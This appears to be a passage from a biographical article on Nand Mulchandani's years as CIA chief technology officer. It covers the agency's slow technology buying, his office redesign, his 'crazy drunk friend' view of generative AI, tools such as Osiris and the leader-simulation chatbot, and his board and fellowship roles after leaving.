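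The CIA had tried to get round this about 25 years earlier by helping to found In-Q-Tel, a non-profit venture capital fund that invests in companies with technology useful to spies. The fund's successes include the data analytics company Palantir and the company whose product became Google Earth. By Mulchandani's time the agency also wanted ideas from established firms and from startups with other investors. It was cutting back the rules on his chart, and Gallina said it had declassified some material so that companies could learn a little about the problems it wanted to solve.

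A later director's remarks give a rough idea of how far this got. Ratcliffe (2026), in *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit*, said that before he took over in January 2025, acquiring a new technology for the whole agency took up to 24 months on average, and a security assessment then took at least nine more. The process often lasted three years or longer, he said, by which time the technology was out of date.

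If those figures are right, the CIA was still a very slow customer after two and a half years of Mulchandani's work. The figures should be treated with some caution because John Ratcliffe was describing his predecessors' record to praise his own. He also gave no figure for 2022, so buying may have sped up under Mulchandani but remained slow. The acquisitions office also belonged to the directorate. Still, the figures show that the main problem Mulchandani was hired to work on remained unsolved when Burns left.

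Ratcliffe has pushed further in the same direction. In 2026 the CIA introduced a new acquisition framework with central vetting of vendors and a shorter process for authorising software. Ratcliffe said it had led to nearly 400 acquisitions in six months, though he did not say how large they were. Companies now have a single point of contact, the Office of Corporate Partnerships. Mulchandani was still CTO for Ratcliffe's first five months, but no public account connects him with the new framework.

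### The office on the seventh floor

He could change his own office much faster. The CIA gave him space on the floor where its top leaders work. He recalled on the podcast that it had about 400 small rooms, full of safes and paper, from which "you just couldn't see anything". He had almost all of the rooms torn out. His staff moved into the open space, near windows that the old walls had hidden, and he held many of his meetings there.

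The renovation was meant to show visiting entrepreneurs and CIA officers that the agency was changing. Entrepreneurs would find a place that looked like their own offices, with movable desks. Officers from different parts of the agency would come to hear speakers and sit around talking, which Mulchandani admitted "freaks some people out". He often wore jeans, and said he had heard that David Cohen, the deputy director, was complaining in public about the dress code in the CTO's office.

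He had few direct powers over other people's departments, but he could provide a place for them to meet, even if it's easy to mock this as a Silicon Valley executive rebuilding Silicon Valley at Langley. He conceded that only so many people in such a large organisation could pass through it. The nearest thing to an independent judgement of his tenure came from the New York Times five months before he left. It called it "an open question" whether the cultural changes would last and expected that cutting the rules would take years. There doesn't seem to be a later outside assessment.

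### A "crazy, drunk friend"

ChatGPT came out five months after Mulchandani joined the CIA, and questions about generative AI soon took up much of his public speaking. He introduced his best-known comparison, of AI to a "crazy drunk friend", at a cybersecurity conference in September 2023, as Breaking Defense reported in *Treat AI as your ‘crazy drunk friend,’ not like ‘peanut butter’* (2023). He said analysts can become so used to one way of seeing a problem that they miss the others, which he called "conceptual blindness". An AI system's answer, even if wrong, might differ enough from their own thinking to make them consider the problem in another way.

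He explained this at more length in a May 2024 Associated Press interview, *Ex-tech CEO who now manages AI for the CIA* (Bajak, 2024). Generative AI models are probabilistic, so they produce a likely answer, which may be invented. He compared them to a friend at a bar who has drunk too much and may say something false that sets you thinking. Mulchandani thought the models were excellent for poetry and painting, and useful for brainstorming. He would not "yet" use them for precise mathematics or to design an aeroplane, where "close enough" is not acceptable. He was describing the models of 2024, and his opinion about mathematics is now out of date.

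Besides inventing facts, he said, the models could be biased or follow one narrow line of thought too far, which he called the "rabbit hole" problem. The CIA also keeps much of its data separate, often because the law requires it rather than for security. An AI system is most useful when it can draw on all the data at once, but its answers could then reveal information the user isn't allowed to see. He hoped that new methods would let the agency combine data while keeping the encryption and privacy controls in place. An Associated Press report in Fortune (2024) added that adversaries could steal or poison the models.

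He said the agency's most important use of language models was writing summaries. No analyst can read all the foreign news and other public material that the CIA collects each day, so the software condenses it and the analyst follows up on specifics. Analysts still had to be able to cite their data and explain how they reached their conclusions. He wanted AI as a "co-pilot" and insisted that "the human analyst has primacy", especially in judging how far to trust a human source.

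The drunk friend comparison fits brainstorming well but fits this main use less well. Analysts know to check a strange idea from a machine, but they rely on a summary to be accurate. Checking the citations will catch an invented fact, but someone would have to go back to the original material to notice that the software left out an important report.

Osiris was the only large system of this kind that the CIA had disclosed. It is a chatbot similar to ChatGPT that works on public, unclassified and commercially available data. Thousands of analysts across the 18 US intelligence agencies used it, and Mulchandani called it "an absolute home run". The number of users is good evidence that analysts found it helpful, but doesn't show how accurate it was.

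His role in Osiris is less clear. Fortune's version of the interview lists the chatbot among the "projects he oversees", while SecurityWeek's version of the same passage has "agency projects". The second wording is safer because open-source intelligence was one of the directorate's responsibilities.

He was more cautious about the models' abilities than about adopting them quickly. The Special Competitive Studies Project, an advisory group on AI and national security, had just given the intelligence agencies two years to get beyond pilot projects. Mulchandani said the CIA had beaten that timetable "by a big margin" because it already used generative AI regularly. The agency was testing nearly all the leading commercial and open-source models, and it avoided depending on one supplier because each new release overtook the last.

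In January 2025 he told the New York Times about another tool, which lets analysts talk with virtual versions of foreign presidents and prime ministers. The CIA has long written profiles of leaders to predict how they will behave, and the chatbot lets analysts query such a profile. Mulchandani praised it as an app the agency had deployed "in a cheaper, faster fashion". Development took two years, which is quick only compared with the buying process Ratcliffe described.

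Nover pointed out in *Can the CIA's AI chatbot get inside the minds of world leaders?* that the CIA gave no details of the technology, any contractors or how it protects the conversations. The agency has also published nothing on how often the simulated leaders behave like the real ones. That is the crucial question for this tool, because a simulated president can give the kind of confident, believable answer that Mulchandani had warned analysts about.

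The agency has since gone well beyond co-pilots. According to Defense One (2026), it had more than 300 AI projects in 2025 and used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) describes the report as written without human involvement. Michael Ellis, the deputy director, said in April 2026 that within two years AI "coworkers" in all the CIA's analytic platforms would draft key judgments, edit text and check drafts against the agency's standards. He promised that the AI would not think for the analysts. That is close to Mulchandani's position, although drafting a key judgment involves much of the thinking. Ellis expects officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade.

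### After the CIA

Mulchandani left on 21 June 2025, exactly three years after he took the oath. He told FedScoop that he would stay on as an adviser to the agency (*Nand Mulchandani steps down as CTO of the CIA*). On LinkedIn he wrote that he had tried to "fundamentally transform our business model through technology", and that not talking much about the work was an occupational hazard. He planned to return to the technology industry as an entrepreneur, board member and adviser, and to spend some time in academia. His profile named him as founder of "Sharks with Lasers", a reference to a joke in the Austin Powers films. It is unclear whether this is a real company.

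Neither FedScoop nor MeriTalk's *CIA CTO Mulchandani Steps Down After Three Years at the Helm* (2025) named a successor, and the post may have lapsed. In his speech a year later, Ratcliffe described the CIA's new technology organisation in some detail, including the Directorate of Mission Systems, which replaced the Directorate of Digital Innovation and is not responsible for offensive cyber operations or open-source intelligence. He mentioned a procurement executive but no chief technology officer, and the CIA's *Technology at the Agency* page does not mention one either. But the CIA could have filled the job without announcing it.

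On 2 September 2025 Second Front Systems (2025), which sells software services for government use, announced that Mulchandani had joined its board of directors. The company had recently obtained FedRAMP High authorisation, which allows federal agencies to use a cloud service for their most sensitive unclassified data. Mulchandani described the company as "connective tissue" between the technology industry and national security, so the work is similar to what he did at the CIA, though he is now on the seller's side.

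He was still advising the CIA on technology when he joined the board of Second Front, which sells technology to the government. Neither the company's announcement nor Hoover's explains how he keeps the two roles apart. Former officials often join such boards, and there is no evidence that he did anything improper or that the CIA buys from Second Front.

The Hoover Institution made him a visiting fellow for 2025–26 in its Technology Policy Accelerator, which studies new technologies and their effect on international politics. He was to study how to speed up innovation in defence technology and avoid being surprised by a rival's technical advances. He was also a non-resident fellow at Harvard's Belfer Center for Science and International Affairs. It is unclear whether Hoover renewed the fellowship, or what he has published in 2026.
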